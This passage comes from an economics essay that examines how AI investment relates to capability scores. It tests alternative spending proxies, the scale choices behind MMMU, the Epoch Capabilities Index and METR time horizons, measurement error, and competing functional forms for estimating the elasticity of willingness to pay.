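
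### Other measures of the money in AI

An analyst could plot another yearly dollar figure on the vertical axis instead of private investment. Capital expenditure, the money companies spend on long-lived assets such as data centers, covers much of what Quid misses. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) compiles it from company filings for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. The five spent $150 billion in 2023, $226 billion in 2024 and $381 billion in 2025, and their forecasts for 2026, including an analyst estimate for Microsoft, total about $755 billion. Amazon has since raised its forecast from $200 billion to about $220 billion (Fortune, *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year*, July 2026).

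Spending on computing is closer to the cost of the models themselves. Stanford HAI, using data from Epoch AI, puts OpenAI's at $5.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025, and Anthropic's at $2.5 billion and $6.8 billion. Training is only part of this spending. About half of OpenAI's 2025 total went to research and development, which includes training, and the rest to running models for users.

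OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $6 billion in 2024 and over $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News in *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026). The AI Index lists OpenAI at $25 billion and Anthropic at $19 billion in early 2026. Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July, according to a single source cited by Reuters in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (August 2026). OpenAI's had passed $40 billion by mid-August, according to The Business Times in *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (August 2026).

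These measures grew at quite different rates while the best American MMMU score rose nine percent, from 78.2 to 85.4. The last column shows the slope of the line through the two years' values.

| Measure (billion dollars) | 2024 | 2025 | Growth factor | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US private investment | 109.1 | 285.9 | 2.6 | 10.9 |
| Capital expenditure of five companies | 226 | 381 | 1.7 | 5.9 |
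| Compute spending of OpenAI and Anthropic | 8.3 | 23.1 | 2.8 | 11.6 |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue | 6 | 20 | 3.3 | 13.7 |

Two-point slopes are useless as estimates of λ, but they show how much the result depends on the proxy. The choice of proxy can also change the regime assigned to the United States. A line fitted to the five companies' capital expenditure for 2023 to 2025 has a slope of 2.31, which would make the United States resource-led. Gui and Dai's claim that the American label is robust across estimators therefore doesn't extend to this fit.

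The capital expenditure slope is fragile because the filings include spending on warehouses, offices and ordinary cloud servers. A fixed annual amount of this unrelated spending flattens the line because it makes up a larger share of the total in the early years. If it were $100 billion a year, subtracting it would raise the slope from 2.31 to 4.42. Subtracting only $15 billion a year would bring the slope above the threshold.

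Of the four measures, revenue comes closest to willingness to pay. Customers pay it for models they can already use, and it is also what the developer earns in Gui and Dai's model. This choice is supported by an extension of the model in which customers differ in how much they value capability and a single developer sets the price. At the most profitable price, half of the customers buy, and revenue is always one quarter of what the customer who values capability most would pay. Since this fraction is constant, revenue and willingness to pay have the same elasticity.

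Competition breaks this link. With two developers, prices in the extension depend on the gap between their models and fall to zero if the models are equally good. Revenue could then stagnate while customers valued the models more and more. Revenue also excludes consumer surplus, the value users get beyond what they pay. Stanford HAI reports experiments by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who asked American users how much compensation they would accept to give up generative AI for a month. The answers imply a surplus of $112 billion a year in 2025 and $172 billion by early 2026. An ideal measure of willingness to pay would add this surplus to revenue, but there are only two such surveys, compared with three annual observations.

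The practical obstacle to using revenue instead of investment is that revenue data are much sparser outside the United States. The AI Index chart shows revenue of $400 million for Mistral AI, the French company whose scores represent Europe in Gui and Dai's data, and $53 million for the Chinese developer Z.ai. AI companies' revenue figures come from company statements and press reports, and Stanford HAI advises treating them as directional. The limited coverage is probably the best reason to use investment when comparing regions, although revenue would be the better choice for the United States alone.

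### Investment as a bet on the future

Investment in a given year depends on the models investors expect to exist when it pays off. Pairing it with the same year's best score assumes that these expectations follow current capability. On that assumption, the American slope between 2023 and 2024 is 1.76. If investors had instead correctly predicted the next year's best score, the 2023 and 2024 investment figures would be paired with the 2024 and 2025 scores, and the slope would be 5.50.

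Wachter and Wachter instead infer expectations from spending. They ask how much more productive the AI sector must become for the five companies' capital expenditure to break even. In their model, a company adds capital until the last dollar earns just its required return plus depreciation, which makes the profitable stock of capital proportional to productivity. A quarter of AI capital wears out each year. They assume that the $155 billion spent in 2022 only replaced worn-out equipment, so the stock then was $155 billion/0.25 = $620 billion.

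Now let productivity rise by a factor m. Over the four years from 2024 to 2027, the companies must replace a quarter of the old stock, expand the stock from 620 to 620m, and then replace a quarter of the new stock in each of the three remaining years:

155 + 620(m − 1) + 3 × 155m = 2,452.

The right-hand side is actual and projected spending over the four years, in billions of dollars. The solution is m = 2.69, so the spending makes sense if the AI sector becomes about 2.7 times as productive.

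Of the $2,452 billion, $1,090 billion is Wachter and Wachter's own estimate for 2027, a year for which no company had issued formal guidance. If 2027 spending matched the 2026 forecast instead, m would be 2.38. Calculated separately for each company, the required factor ranges from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle.

For later years, Wachter and Wachter assume a 50 percent chance of another jump of the same size in 2029, and again in 2030. They chose 50 percent to represent maximum uncertainty and did not estimate it from the spending. AI then adds between 5 percentage points (no further jump) and 58 percentage points (two more jumps) to cumulative GDP growth by 2030. The lower figure follows from the investment data and the production model, but the data cannot confirm the two jumps that the higher figure assumes.

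Wachter and Wachter stress that their method recovers what managers believe, which may be wrong. The companies could be repeating the fiber-optic boom of the late 1990s, when firms built capacity that demand never justified. They could also be overbuilding in a race, each expecting a market share so large that they can't all get it. Cautious managers, or companies protecting a monopoly, would instead invest too little. Any of these errors would carry over to an estimate of λ based on investment.

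Their model also implies a distortion that would remain even if managers were right about everything. When productivity rises by a factor of 2.69 and companies adjust at once, investment in the first year is about $1,200 billion, nearly eight times its old level, because companies have to build the missing capital as well as replace what wears out. Investment then settles at about $417 billion a year, 2.7 times the old level. The elasticity of investment with respect to productivity is about 2.1 in the first year and 1 once the capital stock has caught up. In reality, construction takes several years, so the surge is spread out. If the jump in American investment in 2025 was partly such a surge, the estimate of 3.46 is too high as a measure of what capability is worth.

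## Checking the capability score

The capability score is harder to check than the investment figure because it is unclear what a score of zero means, or whether a score of 20 represents twice as much capability as a score of 10. The slope of a log-log regression depends on both. Investment data may count the wrong things, but zero dollars has a clear meaning and $20 billion is twice $10 billion.

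### Why the slope needs a meaningful zero

Statisticians classify scales by the comparisons they support. An ordinal scale gives only an order, like the finishing places in a race. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal steps represent equal differences in the quantity, but the zero point is arbitrary. A ratio scale, such as length or money, has a zero that means none of the quantity, so ratios are meaningful too.

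An elasticity compares percentage changes, which depend on where the scale has its zero. Suppose a shop sells twice as much ice cream on a 30 °C day as on a 15 °C day. Temperature and sales both double, so the elasticity is 1. In Fahrenheit, the same temperatures are 86 and 59 degrees, and the elasticity is 1.8. In kelvins, which count from absolute zero, it is 13.7.

If we count capability from some value c instead of from zero, the elasticity changes by a known factor:

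elasticity with respect to (x − c) = elasticity with respect to x × (x − c)/x.

The factor varies with x, so a relation that is a power law on one scale is not a power law on the other. So choosing the score's zero point is part of choosing the model.

MMMU appears to have a natural zero, which is no correct answers. But most of its questions are multiple choice, and Gui and Dai put the chance floor, the score that guessing would earn, near 25. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share q of the questions and guesses the rest with a one in four chance of success. Then

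score = q + 0.25(1 − q), so that q = (score − 0.25)/0.75.

The best American scores of 59.4 in 2023 and 85.4 in 2025 then correspond to knowing 46 and 81 percent of the answers. This is a gain of 76 percent, compared with 44 percent in the raw scores. Dividing by 0.75 does not change the slope, but subtracting 0.25 lowers the American λ from 3.46 to 2.20.

Gui and Dai report that the energy exponent also falls, to about 1.5, and that the labels of all three regions stay the same. Recalculating the four regressions from their data confirms this.

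| Fit | Raw scores | Scores minus 25 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, λ | 3.46 | 2.20 | 36% |
| China, λ | 3.19 | 1.75 | 45% |
| European Union, λ | 1.98 | 1.06 | 46% |
| Three regions, 1+α | 2.47 | 1.47 | 40% |

The labels would not change with any floor up to about 38. Comparing fits doesn't help identify the right floor, because R² for the United States barely changes, from 0.79 with raw scores to 0.77 with corrected ones.

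There is a good reason for the labels to be this stable. At any given x, changing the scale multiplies the elasticities of willingness to pay and of energy use by the same factor, so the larger one stays larger. We can even remove capability from the comparison. Writing v for energy use and eliminating x from the two power laws gives

w = θ(v/k)^(λ/(1+α)).

Scaling is market-led if willingness to pay rises at least in proportion to energy use. This condition does not depend on how we measure capability, but the estimates partly do, because λ comes from one region's scores over three years and 1+α from three regions' scores in one year. This is why the reductions in the table differ.

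### The Epoch Capabilities Index

MMMU tests one kind of skill, while the ECI combines many benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. They assume that every model m has a capability C, that every benchmark b has a difficulty D and a slope s, and that

score of m on b = σ(s_b(C_m − D_b)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. A steep slope means that the benchmark's questions are similar in difficulty, so scores climb quickly once models reach that level. Ho and colleagues then search for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the known scores. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models link their tests.

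Only the difference between C and D enters the formula. Adding 50 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predicted scores unchanged, and so does halving them all and doubling the slopes. The data therefore don't determine the scale's zero or unit, so researchers have to choose both. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of zero and a slope of one. On that scale, OpenAI's GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, or 66 percent more. The published index fixes Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which puts GPT-5 only 19 percent above GPT-4.

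The capability index has an arbitrary zero even though it is built from benchmark scores corrected for guessing. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 tests, not including MMMU, and says that guessing counts as zero on each.

In Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026, the leading American model had 126.19 points in 2023 (GPT-4) and 155.07 in 2025 (GPT-5.2 Pro). Private investment in the United States grew by a factor of 4.25 between the two years, so the elasticity is

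log 4.25 / log(155.07/126.19) = 7.0.

Subtracting 100 from every value of the index, which Epoch AI could have done when it chose the scale, gives 1.9.

The usual remedy for an interval scale is to relate log w to the index itself rather than to its logarithm. By this method, investment rose 5.1 percent per index point, regardless of where the index's zero is. It rose 2.7-fold for a gain as large as the step from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5, a figure that doesn't depend on the index's unit either. But this method assumes that investment grows exponentially with the index, so it does not estimate λ in Gui and Dai's power law. The elasticity of 0.15 implied by the AI Futures Project's revenue figures also assumes exponential growth, and the comparable figure for investment is 0.05.

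Past scores also change when Epoch AI refits the index. GPT-4 scored 125.69 in an earlier edition, and OpenAI's o3-pro scored 148.75 in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* but 147.51 in the September data. These revisions are small compared with the uncertainty in any one edition. The 90% interval for GPT-4 runs from 120.78 to 130.06. Growth in investment per point falls to 4.3 percent with GPT-4 at the lower end of that interval and rises to 6.0 percent with GPT-4 at the upper end.

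### Time horizons

The evaluation organization METR measures a model's capability by its 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A task's length is METR's estimate of how long skilled people need to complete it, and most of the tasks are in software. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gives horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 320 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025. With investment again growing by a factor of 4.25, the elasticity is 0.32, so a doubling of the horizon went with about 25 percent more investment.

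METR later corrected its method, lowering the values for recent models by up to 20 percent (*Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, March 2026). Reducing the later figure by the full 20 percent raises the elasticity only to 0.34, because the reduction is small compared with the horizon's growth.

The table compares the measures, using American investment in 2023 and 2025 only.

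| Capability measure | 2023 | 2025 | Elasticity of investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU score | 59.4 | 85.4 | 3.99 |
| MMMU score minus 25 | 34.4 | 60.4 | 2.57 |
| ECI | 126.19 | 155.07 | 7.0 |
| ECI minus 100 | 26.19 | 55.07 | 1.9 |
| METR's 50% time horizon (minutes) | 3.5 | 320 | 0.32 |

The figures 7.0 and 0.32 describe nearly the same relationship. Ho and colleagues found that the logarithm of the time horizon rises roughly linearly with their capability measure, with an R² of 0.85. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, five points on the index corresponded to about one doubling of the horizon when the index was launched. This implies that investment grew by about 25 percent per five points, close to the 28 percent estimated from the index itself. Some of this agreement is expected, though, because Epoch AI now includes METR's horizons among the index's benchmarks.

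A time horizon fixes the problem of the arbitrary zero, because zero minutes is a true zero. The elasticity is the same whether the horizon is measured in minutes or hours. Using a success rate stricter than 50% wouldn't change the elasticity either, as long as the stricter horizon were a constant fraction of the 50% one.

Using time horizons still doesn't fix the choice of tasks, because buyers pay for much besides software. It doesn't remove the ceiling either. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Time horizons also have no theoretical maximum, so they have no obvious counterpart to x = 1, the point at which Gui and Dai define market size.

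### Whether capability has a natural scale

A broader objection is that general capability has no good scale at all. To say how much a model has improved, an analyst must infer the skill that the test samples from the model's score, then infer general capability from that skill. The analyst can rank two models if each step preserves their order, but can calculate a percentage change in capability only if both steps preserve proportions, and there is seldom any reason to think they do. If a student's exam result rises from 40 to 80, she has improved, but few teachers would conclude that she knows exactly twice as much.

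The ECI's assumed S-shaped curve determines which gains count as equal. Another curve might fit the scores about as well but give different distances between the models. If each benchmark could have a curve of any rising shape, the scores would establish little more than a ranking of the models. The index also depends on which benchmarks exist, and their designers usually aim to separate the latest models. If newer benchmarks separate similar models more sharply than older benchmarks did, the index could rise faster without any change in the pace of progress.

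METR's horizon is measured in minutes, but treating minutes as units of capability leads to odd results. METR's January table gives 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 214 for GPT-5 and 320 for Claude Opus 4.5. On that scale, the 106-minute gain from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5 would be a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Perhaps people need disproportionately more time as tasks get harder, in which case capability is closer to the logarithm of the horizon. But the logarithm is only an interval scale, because its zero depends on whether we measure the horizon in minutes or hours.

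A forecaster needs a score that can be measured and projected and that has a steady relation to investment, but the score doesn't have to measure capability in general. The elasticity of investment with respect to METR's horizon is well defined even if the horizon isn't proportional to any underlying capability. If an analyst expects the horizon to double four more times, an elasticity of 0.32 implies that investment will grow by a factor of 2.4. An analyst who projects the ECI can use investment growth per point in the same way. The comparison between willingness to pay and energy use doesn't require a natural scale for capability, because capability cancels out.

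This reply works for forecasts that use one measure throughout, provided the past relation continues. It doesn't defend claims about the shape of returns, such as Gui and Dai's interpretation of a λ above 1 as a sign of increasing returns. For the same investment and period, the American elasticity is well above 1 with MMMU scores and well below 1 with time horizons, so whether returns to capability are increasing or diminishing depends on the capability measure.

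### Saturation and the choice of scores

Even if we define capability by MMMU, the scores have faults. One is saturation, where scores bunch together as models approach the benchmark's maximum. Gui and Dai acknowledge that saturation understates late progress and so inflates both λ and the energy exponent. The inflation is probably greater for λ, because only the λ regressions use the 2025 scores, which are the highest in the data.

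The ECI gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. The leading American model's score rose 16.5 points from 2023 to 2024 and 12.4 points the next year, about three quarters as much. On MMMU, the second gain in log x was only a third of the first. If it had also been three quarters of the first, the 2025 score would have been about 96 instead of 85.4, and the American λ 2.94 instead of 3.46. This illustrates the effect but doesn't correct for it, because the ECI covers other skills and progress on image questions may really have slowed. Converting scores to odds or error rates would also stretch the top of the scale, but would change the form of the relationship.

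The European score for 2023 has a different problem, because nobody measured it. The model for that year, Mistral AI's Mistral 7B Instruct, handles only text, while MMMU's questions come with images. Gui and Dai therefore extrapolate from MMLU, a text-only test of academic knowledge. Mistral 7B Instruct scored 60.1 on it, and Pixtral 12B, the company's 2024 entry in their data, scored 69.2. Pixtral's MMMU score was 52.5. Assuming the same percentage gap on both tests gives

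52.5 × 60.1/69.2 = 45.6.

The assumption of an equal percentage gap again depends on where the scale's zero is set. If both tests are measured from a chance floor of 25, the missing score becomes 46.8 and the European λ rises from 1.98 to 2.08. If the gap is instead equal in points, the score becomes 43.4 and λ falls to 1.78. A text-only model that had to guess what most of the images showed might have scored only 30, which would lower λ to 0.91. However, no value for the missing score would make the European Union market-led, because with the other five European figures unchanged, the highest λ that any 2023 score can produce is about 2.23, below the threshold of 2.47.

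Using one company to represent a region also makes the European series less reliable. The scores come from Mistral models with a published or extrapolated result, which were not necessarily the company's best. For 2025, Gui and Dai use Mistral Small 3.2. In Epoch AI's data, its predecessor, Mistral Small 3.1, has 127.71 points, while Mistral Medium 3, released in May 2025, has 135.33. The gap is similar in 2023, when Mixtral 8x7B had 118.04 points and the base version of Mistral 7B had 111.79. The European series is therefore probably too low at both ends, which distorts the slope less than an error at one end would.

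It is also unclear whether European scores are the right ones to use. European companies can build products on American models, so investors may care more about the best model available in Europe than about the best one made there. Pairing European investment with American scores gives a λ of 1.84, close to the original 1.98.

For the United States and China, Gui and Dai use the highest score reported in each year. This score tends to overstate the model's ability, because a model is more likely to rank first when chance raises its score. MMMU's validation set has 900 questions, so a model with a true success rate of 80 percent has a standard error of about 1.3 points. If five such models each answered a different set of 900 questions, the highest score would be about 1.5 points too high on average. The actual bias is smaller because all models answer the same questions, but it grows with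 the number of models tested.

The date within the year at which the score is taken matters more. OpenAI's o1, the leading model of 2024 on the ECI with 142.67 points, came out on 17 December, after companies had raised most of that year's money. At the end of June the leader was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with 130. Fitting all three years of American investment to the year-end leaders gives growth of 5.0 percent per point, while fitting it to the end-of-June leaders gives 6.6 percent.

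### Random error in the score

Scores also vary for reasons that have nothing to do with capability, such as the wording of prompts. Random error in investment only adds scatter around the line, but random error in the score makes the line flatter. To see why, let X* be the logarithm of true capability and X = X* + u the logarithm of the recorded score. Suppose that

W = a + λX* + e,

and that the error u is unrelated both to X* and to e. Statisticians call this classical measurement error. In a large sample, the least-squares slope is

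Cov(X, W)/Var(X) = λ · Var(X*) / (Var(X*) + Var(u)).

The error is unrelated to W, so it adds nothing to the covariance in the numerator, but it increases the variance in the denominator. The slope therefore shrinks toward zero.

The three American log scores have a variance of 0.0239. If the scores were typically off by five percent, u would have a variance of about 0.0025, and true capability would account for 90 percent of the variance in the scores. A measured slope of 3.46 would then imply a λ of 3.86. Sampling questions alone produces an error of only one or two percent, which hardly affects the estimate of λ. A larger error is plausible if MMMU is used as a proxy for a broader notion of capability.

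Nobody knows the variance of u, but running the regression in the other direction puts a limit on its effect. An analyst fits log x to log w and inverts the slope. In a large sample this gives

Var(W)/Cov(X, W) = λ + Var(e) / (λ · Var(X*)),

which is too high when λ is positive, because it attributes all the scatter to the score. The true λ lies between the two results. For the United States, the squared deviations of log w sum to 1.086 and the products of the deviations sum to 0.248, so the upper limit is 1.086/0.248 = 4.38.

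| Fit | Usual direction | Reverse direction |
|---|---|---|
| United States, λ | 3.46 | 4.38 |
| China, λ | 3.19 | 5.97 |
| European Union, λ | 1.98 | 2.51 |
| Three regions, 1+α | 2.47 | 2.54 |

Classical measurement error in the capability scores would therefore strengthen the case for labelling the United States and China market-led. The European range just overlaps with that of the energy exponent, so Europe could in principle also be market-led, with error in the scores obscuring it.

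These ranges show the effect measurement error could have in a very large sample. They are not confidence intervals, because they leave out the much greater uncertainty from having only three observations.

The ranges are valid only if u is unrelated to X*. Saturation breaks this condition if scores fall further short of true capability as models improve, because u then becomes more negative as X* rises. Recorded scores then vary too little, which makes the line too steep in both regressions. In the example with a 2025 score of 96, the two regressions give 2.94 and 3.16, so the whole range lies below the original lower limit of 3.46. The chance floor has a similar effect at the bottom of the scale. Measuring scores from 25, the chance level, lowers the American range to between 2.20 and 2.84 and also lowers the energy exponent.

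## Testing whether the elasticity is constant

Even with perfect figures for investment and capability, a single λ would describe the market only if buyers responded in the same way at every score and in every year. With an elasticity of 3.46, a ten percent better score raises willingness to pay by 39 percent, whether the score goes from 40 to 44 or from 80 to 88. The power law has no threshold at which a useless model becomes worth buying, and no point below 100 at which customers decide that a model is good enough.

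Gui and Dai's model covers a single technological phase, and they don't claim that λ stays constant forever. They write that returns may diminish as the technology matures and its main applications saturate. Developers might, for instance, improve models mainly through more training in one phase and by letting them use more computing while answering in another. The American data probably span both, because OpenAI's o1, which led the ECI at the end of 2024, reasons at length before it answers, unlike GPT-4, the leader in 2023. If each phase has its own λ, the data contain one observation from the first phase and two from the second.

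### Two slopes from three years

If the elasticity were constant, the slopes between successive years would differ only because of noise.

| Region | Slope 2023–2024 | Slope 2024–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.8 | 10.9 |
| China | 0.4 | 16.1 |
| China, Quid's figures throughout | 0.4 | 2.2 |
| European Union | 4.0 | 0.4 |

The elasticity seems to rise in the United States and China and fall in Europe. Europe's first slope, over scores from 45.6 to 52.5, is ten times as steep as China's, over scores from 45.9 to 70.3. No single rising curve passes through both sets of points, even with a different market size for each region, so an elasticity that varies with the score can't explain the whole pattern. Noise or regional events must account for part of it.

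An obvious test for curvature is to compare the two American slopes, which differ by 9.2. If d₁ = 0.275 and d₂ = 0.088 are the two gains in log score, and s is the noise level, the standard error of this difference is

s · √(1/d₁² + 1/d₂² + (1/d₁ + 1/d₂)²) = 19.2s.

The regression's noise estimate of 0.479 gives a standard error of 9.2, the same as the estimated bend. The two are equal because both depend only on how far the middle point lies from the line through the other two. For any three points that don't lie on a line, the estimated bend will therefore be exactly one standard error from zero.

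To tell curvature from noise, we need an estimate of the noise from another source. If annual investment typically deviated from its true curve by 10 percent, the American slopes would differ by nearly five standard errors, and a constant elasticity would be hard to defend. If it deviated by about 24 percent, the slopes would differ by two standard errors. Noise that large is plausible, since OpenAI's $40 billion financing round alone equals 14 percent of the 2025 total.

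### Four curves through the same points

The power law makes log investment a linear function of the log score. An analyst could instead use the raw score x, the log odds log(x/(1 − x)), or the log of the inverse error rate, log(1/(1 − x)). Each alternative also has two parameters, but lets the elasticity with respect to the score vary.

| Log investment against | R², US | R², EU | US elasticity at 59.4 | US elasticity at 85.4 | US investment at a score of 95 (billion dollars) |
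|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log score | 0.79 | 0.79 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 311 |
| Raw score | 0.82 | 0.75 | 2.9 | 4.2 | 357 |
| Log odds | 0.88 | 0.74 | 2.4 | 6.7 | 752 |
| Log inverse error | 0.91 | 0.71 | 2.0 | 8.0 | 1,049 |

The power law fits the American data worst and the European data best, so R² is a poor reason to prefer any of these forms. A parabola in the log score fits the American data perfectly and predicts investment of about $1.5 trillion at a score of 95, but it also implies that investment falls as the score rises from 59.4 to about 66.

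The predictions differ so much because the distance from 85.4 to 95 depends on the form. In log scores, it is 29 percent of the advance from 2023 to 2025. In log odds it is 85 percent, and in log inverse error it is slightly more than the whole advance.

The choice of form can also change which regime an analyst infers. If the analyst fits the same form to investment and to energy use, scaling is market-led when the ratio of the investment slope to the energy slope is at least 1.

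| Form | United States | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log score | 1.40 | 1.29 | 0.80 |
| Raw score | 1.28 | 1.42 | 0.92 |
| Log odds | 1.14 | 1.50 | 1.02 |
| Log inverse error | 1.03 | 1.62 | 1.19 |

Europe becomes market-led under the last two forms, and the American margin almost disappears under the last one. Changing the scale can reverse a label here because the investment and energy regressions use different scores.

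Researchers who fit scaling laws face the same choice of functional form, but with much more data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, recommends judging a law by how well it predicts training runs left out of the fit, at the scale where the decision will be made. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) compares functional forms by their errors on held-out points. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024), which studies models that store numbers with fewer bits, also uses held-out data, where one form has an R² of 0.82 and a simpler one has 0.71. It rejects a third form, which fits slightly better, because that form needs more parameters.

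The American data allow only a crude version of this test. Lines through the 2023 and 2024 observations predict 2025 investment of $127 billion with the log score, $131 billion with the raw score, $142 billion with log odds and $149 billion with log inverse error. Actual investment was $286 billion. The forms rank in the same order as before, but even the best predicts only about half of actual investment, so the test gives little reason to trust any of them.

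More data might not settle whether the elasticity is constant. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) studies a standard scaling law in which a model's error falls toward a floor as its size and training data grow. The law has five parameters, and quite different combinations can fit almost equally well. The paper's algorithm divides the possible combinations into regions, calculates the best fit each region could contain, and discards regions where even that fit would be too poor. In a synthetic example, two fits within one percent of the best possible fit were extrapolated to 300 times the scale of the data, and their predictions of the computing power needed for a given performance differed 74.6-fold. On four real datasets, fits at least as good as the one from the usual procedure differed 14- to 146-fold. Some of that range is due to the usual procedure not always finding the best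 fit.

A least-squares line has a unique best fit, so Gui and Dai's regressions don't have this problem. The ambiguity comes from the earlier choice of what to put on the horizontal axis. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling laws and found that even small changes in an equation's form can imply different assumptions about how the variables interact. Among the papers that state their number of data points, the smallest sample is four, one more than Gui and Dai have for each region.

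### Reasons for each form

We can't distinguish between the forms using the data, so the choice has to rest on theory. The power law has a simple justification. Suppose a job takes λ steps, the model gets each one right with probability x, and the job is worth θ only if every step succeeds. Its expected value is θx^λ. On this reading, an exponent of 3.46 means a typical job takes three or four steps, each as difficult as an MMMU question.

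But real jobs differ in length, and the market's elasticity is an average of their exponents, weighted by each job's current value. Better models raise the value of long jobs proportionally more, which shifts the weights toward higher exponents. The market's elasticity therefore rises with capability, even though each job follows an exact power law.

Thresholds cause a similar problem. CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, has suggested that relatively small improvements may unlock valuable capabilities even when returns to computing power are sharply diminishing. If a buyer needs a certain level of performance, the elasticity for that buyer is zero below and above that level and undefined at the level itself. A market with many such buyers can still have a smooth curve, but it is a power law only if the buyers' thresholds follow a particular distribution. For example,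 if many buyers need a score of about 90, the elasticity will be high near 90 and lower above it.

Using the raw score assumes that every extra point raises willingness to pay by the same percentage, about 5.1 percent in the American fit. This is convenient, but there is no obvious reason why the step from 98 to 99 should raise it by the same percentage as the step from 60 to 61.

Log odds have better support because they reverse the S-shaped curve in the model behind the ECI. A straight line in log odds therefore means that investment grows exponentially with the underlying capability.

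Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, give an argument for the inverse error rate. If a question requires many correct tokens (the pieces of text a model produces one at a time), the chance of an error on it is roughly proportional to the model's average loss per token. This loss falls as a power of training compute, so the log of the inverse error rises in a straight line with the log of compute, although halving the error takes roughly 90 times the compute. The inverse error rate also relates to task length. If each step fails independently with a small probability ε, the number of steps a model can complete with overall success rate q is approximately

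n = −log q / ε.

Halving ε thus doubles the length of the tasks the model can handle. Someone who pays for longer tasks might care about 1/ε, and a straight line in log inverse error would then mean a constant elasticity with respect to task length. But MMMU errors are a poor measure of ε for software work. The best American model's error rate fell from 40.6 to 14.6 percent, which would imply tasks about three times as long, while METR's measured horizon grew about ninetyfold between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5.

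Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, makes a bolder claim in *Three Observations* (February 2025). He writes that a model's intelligence is roughly the log of the resources used to train and run it, and that the value of linear gains in intelligence is "super-exponential". He therefore sees no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop in the near future.

The two claims together contradict a constant elasticity. Let R be resources and I = log R intelligence. If value were merely exponential in intelligence, it would be

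e^(bI) = R^b,

a power law in resources with elasticity b. Super-exponential value means that b keeps rising. Once it exceeds 1, each extra percent of resources adds more than one percent of value, so there is a clear case for spending more.

If intelligence is measured by log inverse error, the American slope rises from 0.8 in the first interval to 2.4 in the second, as Altman would expect, but the European slope falls from 4.2 to 0.3. Altman offers no data for his claim about value, and he runs a company that depends on investors believing it. His argument also requires a measure of intelligence that can rise indefinitely, but an MMMU score has a maximum.

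### The ceiling at 371 billion dollars

Because no score can exceed 100, the fitted power law caps American willingness to pay at θ, or $371 billion, only 30 percent more than investors committed in 2025. If investment exceeds that cap, a forecaster who keeps the law has to attribute the excess to noise or to a larger θ.

The limit already looks too low for another proxy, the capital expenditure that Wachter and Wachter compiled for five companies. A power law fitted to those data has a limit of $478 billion, well below the roughly $755 billion forecast for 2026. This doesn't statistically refute the power law, because any θ estimated from three points is imprecise, but it shows how soon a forecast from the fitted curve can fail.

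The ceiling also affects the factor by which the policymaker in Gui and Dai's model scales up the developer's profit. They calculate this factor by dividing an estimate of AI's annual benefit to the wider economy, $441.89 billion, by the sum of the three regional ceilings and adding 1, which gives 1.88. Ceilings from the raw-score fits would give 1.66. With log odds or inverse error there would be no ceiling, so the factor couldn't be calculated this way.

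The log odds and inverse error forms have the opposite problem, because their predicted investment grows without limit as the score approaches 100. At 99, log odds give $3.8 trillion and inverse error gives $9.4 trillion. At 99.9, inverse error gives about $215 trillion, more than the world economy produces in a year. A few MMMU questions with wrong answer keys could keep even a perfect model from scoring this high, so these predictions depend heavily on the quality of the few questions a model still gets wrong.

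This would matter less if the data covered a wide range. A common rule of thumb is that a power law should look roughly straight on a log-log plot over at least two orders of magnitude (a factor of 100) on both axes. The relation between body size and metabolic rate, which holds from bacteria to whales, easily meets this standard. The American scores span a factor of 1.44 and investment a factor of 4.25. MMMU scores could never span a factor of 100, because guessing scores about 25 and the maximum is 100. Over a short range, almost any smooth curve resembles a power law, so a constant elasticity may be a reasonable approximation between 59 and 85 and still fail at 95.

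### Bounded and unbounded measures

Whether value has a ceiling also determines whether staying ahead is worthwhile. Fogelson and colleagues compare a frontier developer, whose spending on training compute grows exponentially, with one on a fixed budget. Hardware and algorithms improve for both, so the fixed-budget developer's effective compute also grows, but more slowly. Fogelson and colleagues call a performance measure "meek" if the gap between the two developers eventually shrinks to zero, and "mighty" if it doesn't.

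Every bounded measure is meek, because both developers approach the same limit. An unbounded measure that grows smoothly enough is meek if it grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, and mighty otherwise. A benchmark score is therefore meek, while the log of its inverse error rate is mighty, even though each can be calculated from the other.

Suppose a frontier model scores 99 and a cheaper one 95. Under the American power law, the frontier model is worth $359 billion and the cheaper one $311 billion, a premium of 15 percent. Under the curve that uses log inverse error, which comes from the same three observations, the frontier model is worth nine times as much as the cheaper one. A developer who believes the first curve has little reason to pay for the last four points, but one who believes the second should spend heavily on them.

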